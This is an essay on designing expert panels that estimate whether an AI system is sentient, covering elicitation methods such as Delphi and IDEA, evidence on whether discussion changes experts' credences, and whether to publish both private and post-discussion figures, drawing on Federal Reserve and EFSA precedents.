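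Panel members could also use Chandaria and colleagues' distinction between indicators that are inapplicable, applicable but confounded, and applicable and valid. An indicator is inapplicable if measuring it makes no sense for the kind of system being assessed, in which case its absence should change nobody's credence. A chatbot's talk of pain is applicable but confounded if it could come from imitating people. A neuroscientist who counts the absence of a brain rhythm against a chatbot's sentience has probably treated an inapplicable indicator as a negative result, and a colleague can point this out without debating which theory is right.

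### Does argument move deep commitments?

If experts readily changed their theory weights for good reasons, a panel would have less reason to handle the weights separately. Studies of long arguments between experts suggest that such commitments seldom change much, although the best of these studies are about other subjects.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts in various fields and 89 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on short-term questions) estimated the chance of human extinction and other disasters. They first made forecasts alone and later worked in teams that mixed the two groups, with rewards for persuasive reasoning. After months of this, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Few participants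 had changed their minds substantially.

The institute later scored the tournament's short-term questions that had resolved by 2025. The experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. People's accuracy on these questions wasn't clearly related to how high they had put the long-term risk, so learning the short-term answers didn't settle their disagreement about that risk. A sentience panel should expect the same if it tries to choose between its members' theories by asking who best predicted a chatbot's behaviour.

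The institute then brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Half were worried about AI and half were sceptical. Over eight weeks in 2023 they read each other's arguments and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments. The best short-term crux would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

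The project still clarified the dispute. When the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of the disagreement was about timing and what the world is generally like, which the single figure for 2100 did not show.

Experts may be less stubborn than these studies suggest. The adversarial collaboration chose people for their strong disagreement, and members of a sentience panel may have weaker views. In Vinokur and Burnstein's experiments, students in evenly split groups moved much closer together, especially on unfamiliar topics. A lack of movement also isn't always a fault, because hearing arguments again shouldn't have changed the credences of participants who already knew them.

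Experiments can sometimes supply new evidence where the arguments are already familiar. In April 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of global workspace theory and integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal integration. Proponents of both theories helped set the predictions in advance. As Heffernan recounts in *Our Consciousness Is Linked to Our Humanity, and AI Should Extend It*, the researchers measured the brain activity of 256 people, and the results matched some predictions of each theory but challenged central claims of both. Integrated information theory had predicted sustained synchrony at the back of the cortex, and workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity when an image disappeared, but the test found neither as predicted. Supporters of each theory offered explanations for the failures and did not abandon it.

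The test did provide evidence. Suppose a member gives theory A a weight of 0.5, and thinks a failed prediction is 40% likely if A is true and 80% likely if it isn't. The failure halves the odds, so the weight should fall to about 0.33. A committed supporter may say that the prediction depended on extra assumptions about timing or the measuring equipment, so failure was nearly as likely if A is true as if it isn't. In that case, the supporter's weight should hardly move. Panel members can usefully argue about that likelihood ratio, and the organisers should ask for it before a result appears, when nobody yet knows which answer would protect a favourite theory.

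### Discussing indicators and protecting theory weights

These findings support having panel members record their theory weights and bridge assumptions privately before they discuss the indicators. Birch's realistic possibilities could supply part of the list of theories. Members would then discuss the indicators fully, including what each theory implies about the system. The report would publish the weights and assumptions separately from its conclusions about the system, so a reader who thinks the panel gives too little weight to biological theories could substitute a different weight and recalculate.

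Panel members can learn most from each other by discussing the indicator questions, since agreement on the weights would be hardest to interpret. In a comment on *Introduction to the Digital Consciousness Model (DCM)*, Shiller, who helped to build the model, says that he has a favourite stance and thinks he has good reason for it, but didn't try to persuade anyone to give it more weight because he wanted something that people who disagree could accept. That is a sensible rule for an organiser, but a panel member with a good argument for a stance should be free to make it.

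In practice, the two kinds of judgment can't be kept fully apart. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* gives the example of an indicator question about whether a system consistently prefers some activities to others. An expert's answer may depend on what they think a preference is, which may be connected to whether they think machines can be conscious. So a panel that believes it is discussing an observable fact may be repeating its disagreement about theories. Members can reduce the problem by describing the test before deciding what to call it. They can all check the claim that "the system chose the same activity in 90 of 100 conversations with different instructions," even if they disagree about whether that is a preference.

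Theory weights may also need to depend on what the theories imply. If a theory implied that ELIZA was sentient, most people would reasonably trust it less. The formula Chandaria and colleagues use instead assumes that evidence about the system provides no information about which level is critical. A commenter on Shiller and colleagues' post similarly complains that people go badly wrong when they guess the weights of several models without considering what each model produces.

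But a member can use the same reasoning to reach any conclusion. Someone who is certain that chatbots can't feel could cut the weight of every theory that makes sentience likely, thereby assuming the answer to the panel's question. If members record their weights before discussing the indicators, the panel can see such changes. A member can still revise a weight later, but should explain why the implication counts against the theory without assuming that the system isn't sentient.

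To protect the weights members give to theories, a panel should keep the figures private but still allow arguments about the theories. Argument can expose a mistake even when it can't settle which theory is right. For example, a strict version of Chandaria and colleagues' model assumes that any system with the right computation must also show the right behaviour. They reject that assumption as a general rule because people with complete locked-in syndrome are awake and conscious but cannot move or speak. A philosopher who raised that case in a meeting would give the other members a good reason to reconsider, and they could recognise it without knowing the philosopher's theory weights.

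## How to run a second private round

To let members argue freely while their figures stay private, organisers have to decide what members see, when they talk and how they answer the second time. People who collect expert judgments in other fields have faced these decisions for decades without settling on one method. Soares, Colson and colleagues, in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, compared five protocols for healthcare decisions because no prescriptive guidance was available. With no single standard to adopt, a sentience panel can borrow from four procedures that combine private answers with some exchange between experts.

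### Four procedures

In the Delphi method, experts usually never meet. They answer a questionnaire alone, receive an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early trial at the RAND Corporation in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut US arms production by a set amount. The highest first estimate was about 100 times the lowest. After five questionnaires, the highest was about twice the lowest, though nobody could check whether the experts had converged on the right number.

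In the nominal group technique, people meet in one room and first write their answers in silence. The technique is called "nominal" because at this stage they are a group in name only. They then read their answers out in turn, discuss them mainly to clarify them, and vote or estimate privately.

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. In the procedure Hemming describes in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, experts study the problem and submit a private first estimate. They then receive feedback on the estimates, hold a facilitated discussion, and submit a second anonymous estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates.

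The Sheffield framework, SHELF, starts in much the same way. Experts privately describe their uncertainty about some quantity, and the facilitator displays their answers as curves. But after discussing the curves, the group agrees on a single one. The facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after reading the evidence and hearing the discussion, so an expert can accept the result without giving up a different personal view.

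| Procedure | What members see before the last answer | When they talk | Who produces the final figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | An anonymous summary of answers, often with reasons | Usually never, except through written comments | Organisers, from the last round of private answers |
| Nominal group | Answers that members read out themselves | After everyone has written alone | Organisers, from private votes or estimates |
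| IDEA | First estimates, without names | After seeing the first estimates | Organisers, from second private estimates |
| SHELF | First curves for each expert | After seeing the first curves | The group, which agrees on one curve |

SHELF is the least suited to a sentience panel's main question. A curve can describe uncertainty about a number of bombs, but a system is either sentient or not, so the group would have to agree on a single probability, which might not match any member's own. SHELF would work better for some smaller questions. Before an experiment, for example, the panel could agree on a curve for how often the system will still give up points to avoid "painful" outcomes after researchers suppress its internal state. The panel could then judge its curve against the result.

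### Do second answers improve?

In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five comparisons, less accurate in one and about equal in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures. These counts don't show how large the gains were, and many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions.

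An earlier experiment by Rowe and Wright is more useful for deciding what to circulate. They gave some forecasters statistics about their peers' answers and gave others reasons. Those who received reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their changes tended to be towards the truth. This supports circulating members' reasons even if their credences stay sealed.

In 2011, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong compared four methods by having 227 people answer ten factual questions with percentages, using ordinary meetings, nominal groups, Delphi or prediction markets. The differences in accuracy between the four methods could have been due to chance. Delphi was more accurate than the average of people's earlier individual estimates, whereas nominal groups improved little on it. But the task did not give anyone facts that the others lacked, and sharing such facts is the best reason for a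 sentience panel to talk. Participants also preferred talking in person to communicating by computer, which may matter if organisers want busy experts to stay until the end.

Researchers have tested IDEA on questions about the future whose answers they could later check. Hanea, McBride and colleagues tested the procedure on geopolitical events and reported that it performed well against the alternatives (*Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, 2017). Hemming, Walshe and colleagues randomly divided 76 people into eight groups to estimate 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef (*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 2018). Group averages were nearly always more accurate than individual estimates, and the second round improved both. Part of the benefit came from clearing up ambiguous wording, which could also help a sentience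 panel even if nobody changes their mind about whether computers can feel.

A newer test by Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues was less encouraging. They used an IDEA-style procedure to predict which findings from early COVID-19 papers would replicate. Participants judged 100 claims, and the researchers ran new studies of 29 of them. After discussion, experienced groups classified 61% of those 29 claims correctly and beginners 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The beginners had changed their estimates more. Expertise may make people revise their estimates less without making them more accurate, at least on questions this uncertain.

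These studies tested whole procedures, so they can't show which part improved the second estimates, such as seeing the first ones or talking. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2022) reviews the common design choices and the evidence for each, and calls for larger experiments that others can repeat. The case for a second round on a sentience panel therefore rests mostly on what members can correct or tell each other during the discussion, because asking again may do little by itself.

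### How recent AI panels did it

Three recent projects have used these procedures on questions about AI. The smallest, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025), was a two-hour online workshop with cybersecurity experts. For each of five hacking tasks, the experts estimated how likely criminals would be to create working malware if that task were the hardest their language model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to see and discuss each other's estimates, and two and a half to revise their own.

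Two groups of experts worked with the same material. One came to think that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would help criminals considerably, since many have limited skills. The other decided that tidy puzzles were weak evidence about real attacks, which are messier, and gave lower probabilities. Only seven people finished, so the groups may have differed from the start. Still, a report from either group alone would have left out the main disagreement.

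Two of the experts had misread the question. Although all the participants could see each other's figures, the organisers confirmed the misreading only in conversations after the workshop, and then excluded those two experts' answers. Some participants also felt pushed to make each estimate higher than the last because the tasks came in order of difficulty. A sentience form that lists theories from the most restrictive to the most generous could have a similar effect, so organisers should give each member the theories in a different random order.

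The December 2025 project allowed far more time. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. After simple calibration exercises, each expert had to make about 50 sets of estimates for one type of ransomware attack. Each set consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two. The experts worked alone, met online to discuss their estimates with superforecasters as facilitators, and then estimated alone again. The organisers combined only the second estimates. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which describes the method in full, a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work.

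Even careful experts made odd mistakes. One apparently ignored the baseline estimate for attackers without AI and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave identical estimates for every task linked to one part of the attack, regardless of difficulty. An organiser can catch such mistakes before the discussion if somebody checks the private forms.

Barrett and colleagues also simulated five experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of cybersecurity specialists. They used only one round because, in early tests, a second did not significantly change the quality of the estimates. A likely reason is that all five simulated experts drew on the same model, so a second round added little new information. Human members who have all read the same dossier and know nothing else would similarly have little new information to share.

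The largest of the three projects, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used Delphi. The 272 experts answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. Between rounds they received bar charts of the ratings, anonymous comments and summaries of those comments. At least some of the summaries were AI-generated. A sentience panel should have a person write its summaries, because it would be awkward to have a language model summarize a dispute about whether language models can suffer.

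One of the 24 risks in the study was "AI welfare and rights". The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, but none was harm to an AI system, so the researchers told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. The experts found this difficult, and several noted that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing. The researchers left these ratings out of their main charts and warned readers not to take low ratings as a judgment that the risk was unimportant. A second round doesn't fix a poorly framed question, so organisers need to test the wording before the first round.

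### Blank forms or pre-filled ones

In the Delphi study, the later questionnaires came prefilled with each expert's previous answers to reduce the burden on participants. That was understandable, since they were rating many risks several times. A sentience panel asks far fewer questions, and prefilled answers could do more harm there.

When the form already shows a member's old answer, keeping it takes less effort than changing it. The old figure may also act as an anchor. An unchanged answer could then mean that the member reconsidered the evidence and reached the same view, or that they skipped the question. Suppose all nine members of a panel would move by ten points if they reconsidered, but three skip the question. The average movement would be 6.7 points, and readers would underestimate the discussion's effect.

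Pre-filling the second-round form with members' earlier figures probably makes them seem less willing to change their minds than they are, whereas showing them each other's figures tends to make them converge. These effects partly cancel, so a study that does both could produce a moderate amount of movement that means very little. No trial appears to have compared pre-filled and blank forms in a Delphi study, so the size of the pre-filling effect is unknown.

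With a blank form, by contrast, a member who can't remember whether they wrote 15% or 20% may record a change of mind that never happened. But a fresh second answer can also contain information that a copied one lacks. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found in 2008 that when people guessed the answer to the same factual question twice, the average of their two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. The benefit was larger when three weeks separated the guesses.

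A two-step form largely avoids both problems. The member first enters a new credence without seeing the earlier one. The form then displays the earlier figure, and the member either confirms the new one or corrects it and gives a reason. The custodian keeps both entries. Organisers can also include a question that the panel won't discuss, such as the probability that honeybees are sentient. If answers to that question move by four points on average, a four-point change in the credence about the AI system is probably noise. The comparison is rough, since discussing theories could shift members' views about bees too.

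### When to open the first figures

IDEA's organisers show members the first estimates before the discussion. Yet Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people who already know each other's preferences pay less attention to the facts that follow. These findings conflict with IDEA's practice, but they come from a different kind of task. People forecasting conditions on a reef can look up much of the same information. Seeing each other's estimates helps them find out who has misunderstood a question and which questions deserve the most time. The preference experiments used hidden profiles, in which a group can make the wrong choice if it ignores a fact that only one member holds. A panel with an interpretability researcher, a specialist in training data and a scientist who studies animal behaviour is closer to a hidden profile.

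A panel can get most of the benefits of early disclosure without showing members each other's forms. A custodian who is not on the panel can read the sealed forms and ask members about apparent mistakes. The facilitator can use the same forms to plan the agenda, and can tell members what they disagree about most, such as whether a workspace in a computer would work as it does in a brain, without revealing who is on each side or how many.

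If the first-round figures stay sealed until members have submitted the second form, seeing the panel's mean can't influence their second credences. Opening the figures after members exchange evidence, but before they argue about what it means, would be a reasonable compromise, but anchoring and deference would still affect the second credences, and nobody could separate those effects from learning. Suppose a member moves from 10% to 18%. The member might have accepted a finding that doubles the odds, from 1:9 to 2:9, or might have seen that the panel's mean was 26% and moved halfway towards it.

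Opening the figures only at the end also shows what members say when they haven't seen the average, which no one could work out if they had. If moving towards the average improves credences, anyone can make that adjustment with simple arithmetic once the figures are public, using whatever weight they think right. Pooling can therefore wait until after the discussion, which is the only chance to correct a misreading or share a finding.

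The main drawback of sealing the credences until after the second form is that members can't use each other's credences as evidence when they fill it in. Someone at 50% who learns that eight well-informed colleagues are all below 5% has a good reason to check their own thinking. Members will also guess each other's leanings from what they argue during the discussion, even if the chair stops them from announcing numbers.

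The overall credence, the theory weights and the bridge assumptions are still better opened late, because a colleague's confidence is hardest to interpret on these figures and readers will most want to compare them before and after. Members who want to respond to the opened figures can submit a third credence, clearly labelled as such. Estimates that someone can check can be opened earlier. If members have guessed how often the training data describes the pain test, for example, the facilitator can show the guesses as soon as the evidence session begins, because a search of the data will correct any error that members copy from one another.

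This recommendation combines findings from different experiments, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole. An organisation that runs many panels could test it by randomly choosing which panels reveal their members' figures early. It could then compare how much members change their figures, how many privately held findings come up in discussion, and how often members catch factual mistakes.

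### A four-week schedule for nine members

The schedule below assumes nine members, a facilitator who submits no credence, a secretary and an outside custodian. It takes four weeks, about as long as the upper estimate for one of the cyber-risk models, but the members would spend much less of that time working.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 11 January | Organisers send everyone the same dossier, the question and a practice form | A member has an older version, or evidence that nobody has added |
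| Friday 15 January | Members restate the question in their own words, and the facilitator sends the same clarifications to all | Members describe different systems, or confuse sentience with consciousness |
| Friday 22 January | Members submit their first sealed forms | Sentience is more probable than consciousness, theory weights don't add up to 100, or a member gives one answer throughout |
| Monday 25 to Wednesday 27 January | The custodian asks about apparent mistakes, and the secretary lists the findings | A query hints at what others wrote, or the list omits a finding that only one member knew |
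| Thursday 28 January | The secretary circulates the findings and reasons without credences | A sentence reveals somebody's figure |
| Tuesday 2 February | Members go through the evidence in two rooms, one of five people and one of four | Somebody announces a credence, or a finding on the list never comes up |
| Wednesday 3 February | All nine compare the rooms' conclusions and argue about the theories | The rooms disagree and nobody asks why, or members start negotiating a joint number |
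| Friday 5 February | Members submit their second sealed forms | Members have compared answers, or reasons mention only what colleagues think |

The custodian opens both sets of forms on Monday 8 February, after confirming that all nine members have submitted the second one.

The organisers should ask each member to restate the question, including which system they are judging and what would make the answer "yes". This takes each member about ten minutes and could have caught the two misreadings in the cybersecurity workshop before anyone gave an estimate.

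The custodian's questions about apparent mistakes can hint at other members' answers. A member who is asked "Are you sure about 60%?" will suspect that everyone else gave a lower number. The custodian should ask only about inconsistencies within a member's own form, and should send every member at least one routine question so that nobody can infer anything from being asked. Some odd forms will turn out to be sincere. For example, a member who puts the system's chance of sentience at zero on every theory may be certain that no computer can feel, which would make the form consistent.

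The custodian should not query a member's estimate just because it is far from the others. Barrett and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's mean, as they might if they took the disagreement into account. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. They suggest that a low correlation may point to systematic overconfidence or underconfidence, but note that all the experts might be far from the truth. On a question as open as sentience, a member who gives a narrow range far from the mean could be the only one who has understood the evidence.

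On 2 February the panel meets as two groups in separate rooms because, according to Murray and colleagues, groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion. Murray and colleagues put people from the same organisation in different groups, and a sentience panel should do the same. Each group needs someone who can explain the system's internals. If both groups need the same expert, that person can join one and visit the other as a witness. Before comparing notes, each group writes a page on what the findings imply about the system, without giving credences. If one group treats the point-giving test as strong evidence and the other dismisses it, the members have a specific disagreement to examine the next day.

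The second form asks every expert for a reason, whether or not their credence has changed, so that no one can avoid work by choosing a particular answer. Many Delphi studies ask for an explanation only from people whose answers are far from the rest, which gives busy experts an incentive to move towards the middle. Asking only those who change their answers would give experts an incentive to keep their first answer.

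A member gives a good reason by naming the finding or argument and estimating its effect. A member who moves from 10% to 18% might write that the search of the training data made imitation less likely, and that this doubled the odds of sentience. If the member reports 18% but writes that the finding multiplied the odds by five, which would give about 36%, the custodian should ask which figure the member meant. A member who hasn't moved should name whatever came closest to changing their mind and explain why it didn't. They can write "I already knew about the test and had counted it", but "nothing new" isn't enough if the secretary's list contains three findings that were missing from their first form.

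Organisers can repair most failures they notice before 5 February. If a finding never came up, they can hold another session and move the deadline. If somebody announces a credence, the organisers can't undo it, but they can record who heard it and when. Having two rooms also helps here, since members in the other room may still be unaffected.

Members who drop out cause a different problem. In the Delphi study, 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds, and a small panel is much more sensitive to dropouts. Suppose the nine first credences are 2%, 4%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 15%, 35%, 45% and 50%, with a mean of about 19%. If the member at 50% leaves and nobody else changes their mind, the mean falls to 15.5%. Organisers should compare the two rounds using only the members who answered both times, and keep the missing member's first figure on record.

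The second round has worked if all nine members understood the question, heard every finding and gave a specific reason for their second credence, even if the credences still run from 2% to 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

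## Whether to report both figures and how to read the gap

When the custodian opens the forms, a panel of nine has 18 credences for one system, a private one and a post-discussion one from each member. The organisers have to decide which to publish, and whoever commissioned the panel has to know which count towards a decision. These questions matter most when the two sets support different decisions.

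### A verdict that flips

Suppose a developer has promised to take precautions, such as ending tests meant to distress the system, if the panel's mean credence that it is sentient is at least 15%. Before the discussion, the nine members privately write 2%, 3%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 15%, 30%, 40% and 60%. Afterwards they write, in the same order, 4%, 5%, 6%, 8%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 40%. The mean falls from 19.2% to 13.1%, so the promise doesn't require the developer to take the precautions.

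The median is 10% both times. If the organisers take the geometric mean of the members' odds instead, the result falls from 12.5% to 10.6%.

The whole drop in the mean comes from the three members who started at 30%, 40% and 60%. They lowered their credences by a total of 55 points, and the other six members' changes cancel out exactly. If either of the two highest members had kept their original credence, the final mean would have been 15.3% and the developer would have had to act.

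Convergence alone can flip a verdict like this. Most of the private credences are near 10%, but a few high ones pull the mean up to almost twice the median. When everyone moves towards the median, the high members have much further to go than the low ones. The lowest member is eight points below it and the highest is 50 points above. If each member covers a fraction k of the distance to the median,

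new mean = 19.2% − 9.2k percentage points

The mean drops below 15% once k reaches about 0.46. If members move halfway towards the median, the mean falls to 14.6%, although nobody has learned anything about the system. Moving halfway towards the mean would have left it unchanged at 19.2%. But members who haven't seen each other's figures don't know the mean. They pick up from the discussion what most colleagues seem to think, which is probably closer to the median.

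A new finding could have lowered the mean by the same amount. The last column of the table shows what would happen if every member accepted one finding with a likelihood ratio of 0.565.

| | Private | After discussion | If everyone moved halfway to the median | If everyone accepted one finding against sentience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19.2% | 13.1% | 14.6% | 13.1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 5.9% |
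| Geometric mean of odds | 12.5% | 10.6% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Highest minus lowest | 58 points | 36 points | 29 points | 45 points |

The panel's second credences look more like convergence than the effect of one shared finding, because the members with low credences raised them and the median didn't move. Convergence on the median alone would have left the geometric mean of the odds almost unchanged, but it fell by about a sixth. Some consideration may also have counted against sentience, and the members' reasons should show what it was.

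The gap between the two means is not a margin of error, because a large gap can come from one excellent finding and a gap of zero can hide large changes in opposite directions. Seven of these nine members changed their credences, but a reader who compared only the medians would think the discussion had no effect. To interpret the gap, readers need each member's two figures side by side, with the reason for any change.

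### What readers gain from seeing both

A reader who sees only the second set of credences may dismiss the one member at 40%, twice the next-highest figure, as an outlier. The first set shows that three members, a third of the panel, put the chance of sentience at 30% or more after reading the dossier alone. Two of them have since moved to 20% or below. They may have had good reasons, but a regulator should know about their earlier estimates and be able to ask why they lowered them.

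Climate scientists have argued about a similar loss. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out future rapid changes in how ice flows from Greenland and Antarctica. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had directed attention to expected outcomes, and that these numbers became anchored in policymakers' minds. They thought governments now needed to understand the more extreme possibilities that a consensus might exclude or downplay. Oppenheimer was himself a lead author of several IPCC reports, and IEEE Spectrum's interview with him, *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, describes how IPCC authors sometimes omit hotly debated items to get their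 main points across.

*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) summarises a letter to *Science* that called several of Oppenheimer and colleagues' statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk of a large rise in sea level. The 2007 assessment did give fair warning that it could not exclude larger values, but a policymaker who remembered only "18 to 59 centimetres" would have missed it. A sentience panel would have the same problem if it put "13%" in its headline and described the lost dissent in a later paragraph.

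The IPCC case supports publishing the spread of views more clearly than it supports publishing private credences. A panel could answer much of Oppenheimer and colleagues' complaint by publishing all nine final figures. Publishing the private figures too would show the dissent that disappeared during the discussion, which matters only if some of it disappeared for bad reasons.

Publishing both sets of figures also lets other people redo the analysis. Suppose the members who went from 15% to 10% and from 30% to 15% both said they changed their credences because a search had found descriptions of the pain test in the training data. Six months later, the developer admits that its staff searched the wrong dataset. As a first approximation, a regulator can restore those two members' private credences, which brings the mean back to 15.3%. If the panel had published only the final figures, the regulator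 would have to reconvene it to find out how much the mistake affected the result.

### Precedents at the Federal Reserve and in food safety

The US Federal Reserve already collects individual figures before a meeting and lets participants revise them. Four times a year, each governor and regional bank president submits forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation, along with the interest rates they consider appropriate. According to the Federal Reserve's *FAQs*, the first figures are due by the end of the Friday before the meeting, and policymakers can change them until the morning of its second day. A staff memo from the Federal Reserve (2020) gives 7 p.m. the evening before as the deadline for changes at that year's June and September meetings. The Fed then publishes an anonymous "dot plot" in which each dot is one person's view of the right interest rate.

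Fed staff draw up the charts only after the figures are final, so the charts do not show how much anyone changed their figures during the meeting. The Fed's practice is therefore a precedent for collecting figures early, allowing revision and publishing the full distribution without names, but not for publishing both the initial and the final figures.

The dot plot also has a flaw that a sentience panel could easily copy. Saphir (2026) reports in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review* that Fed policymakers concede it doesn't show how each person's forecasts for jobs and inflation affect their view of interest rates. If a panel printed one chart of theory weights and another of credences, readers couldn't see how each member's weights related to their credence. Giving each member a single code name throughout the report would let readers match the two.

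The dot plot may not last. Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chair in 2026, has long argued that this kind of guidance locks policymakers into a path whatever the later data show. Business Standard's *A new US Fed* sums up his view by saying that they can become prisoners of their own words. In June he declined to submit projections but encouraged his colleagues to continue, so the plot had 18 dots for 19 policymakers. His colleagues say greater openness helps the public understand their thinking and makes policy more effective. Warsh remarked that their submissions had come in with pencils that had big erasers, which suggests he didn't think the June dots had locked anyone in.

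In late October, *Fed Holds Rates, but with 2 Dissenters* (Richter, 2026) reported that it was uncertain whether the plot would survive into 2027. On 1 December, *Fed unter Warsh* (2026), published on an investors' site, still predicted a review of the projections, minutes and transcripts by the end of the year.

Warsh's worry applies less to a panel that meets once, because nobody outside sees a figure until the members have submitted both forms. It becomes more serious if the same nine people assess the developer's next model. A member whose published credence was 60% may be reluctant to write 15% a year later, even if only that member and the custodian know whose code name it is. Organisers can assign new code names for each panel, but then readers can't follow one person's views over time.

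The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance, *EFSA Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation*, gives more general support. It starts from the problem that risk assessors often lack data and that unaided expert judgment is often biased. According to *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin et al., 2024), staff training for the guidance covers three standard methods: Sheffield, Delphi and Cooke.

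EFSA's guidance on weighing evidence asks assessors to document every step in enough detail for others to repeat it, to make clear where and how they used expert judgment, and to include enough intermediate results for readers to understand the conclusions. Private credences are an intermediate result. The guidance probably does not require panels to publish them, since a panel could document its steps by stating that it collected private credences and then reporting only the final ones. But readers could not then tell how the panel got from the dossier to 13%.

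EFSA also tells assessors to express overall uncertainty in numbers as far as the science allows, because verbal descriptions are ambiguous and tend to imply value judgments outside the assessors' remit, and because many decisions depend on comparing quantities. A 15% threshold clearly requires such a comparison. If the panel reported only that it had become "somewhat more doubtful" after discussion, readers couldn't tell that the change had decided whether the developer had to act.

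### Reasons for publishing only one set

Two averages may confuse people. A minister who reads "19%" on one page and "13%" on another could reasonably ask which is the answer, and some readers will take the range from 13% to 19% for the panel's uncertainty, although individual members' estimates run from 2% to 60%. EFSA's separate guidance on communicating uncertainty tailors messages to audiences ranging from risk assessors to consumers and food businesses. A sentience panel can do the same with a short, easy-to-follow headline and a full table. In the headline, the panel could state that nine experts put the chance of sentience at 13% on average after discussion, with individual views from 4% to 40%, and that the average had been 19% before three members lowered their figures substantially.

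Dual reporting also gives campaigners more to quote selectively. An advocate for AI welfare could cite the expert who said 60%, and the developer could cite the median of 10%. No format prevents this. After the Fed's June meeting, Warsh described the projections as evenly split between those who wanted to hold or cut rates and those who thought a rise would be necessary. Readers could check that against the dots, where nine policymakers expected a rise, eight no change and one a cut. They could also see that six of the nine expected more than one quarter-point rise, which his summary left out. People can misuse a published distribution, but others can use it to correct them, which they couldn't do if the organisers had released only an average.

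A more serious objection is that private credences are sometimes badly informed. A member who wrote 40% without knowing that the training data contained the pain test had less evidence than they did two weeks later. Presenting both numbers in the same way could suggest that they deserve equal trust. The second should usually count for more, and the report should say so. It can also give the reason for each change, so readers can see that one member corrected a misunderstanding and another gave way to the group. If the custodian found and corrected misread questions before the discussion, few of the private figures should be worthless.

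Deleting those figures because they were badly informed would also require somebody to decide which ones were. The organisers might sincerely judge that the member at 60% "hadn't understood the evidence yet", but they would be less likely to say this of the member at 2% if they shared that member's doubts.

The remaining objection is that members who expect publication will write something safer. If the person who believes 60% writes 35%, the "private" credence no longer measures what that person believes. The best evidence on this comes from the Federal Reserve, where policymakers learned that a record they thought nobody kept was about to become public.

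### What happened when the Fed published its transcripts

Staff had taped Federal Open Market Committee meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were erased afterwards. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts and later extended the policy to new ones, with a five-year delay.

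Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, treated the decision to publish the committee's transcripts as a natural experiment, comparing how 19 members spoke in the four years before and after the change. Alan Greenspan, the chair, had warned Congress in 1993 that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Members might instead have prepared better, knowing that outsiders would judge their work. Hansen and colleagues call this the discipline effect, and they call the pull towards agreement the conformity effect.

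The study analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members take turns presenting their reading of the economy, which they have prepared over several weeks. In the second, the chair proposes a policy and the others respond.

| Average change per member after November 1993 | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +9.5% | +29.9% |
| Separate statements | −10% (could be chance) | −15.7% |
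| Questions asked | −2.5% (could be chance) | −29.4% |
| Numbers mentioned | +53.2% | +44.6% |

Members spoke for longer and cited more figures, but they interrupted and questioned each other less in the policy discussion. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the meetings had become more scripted.

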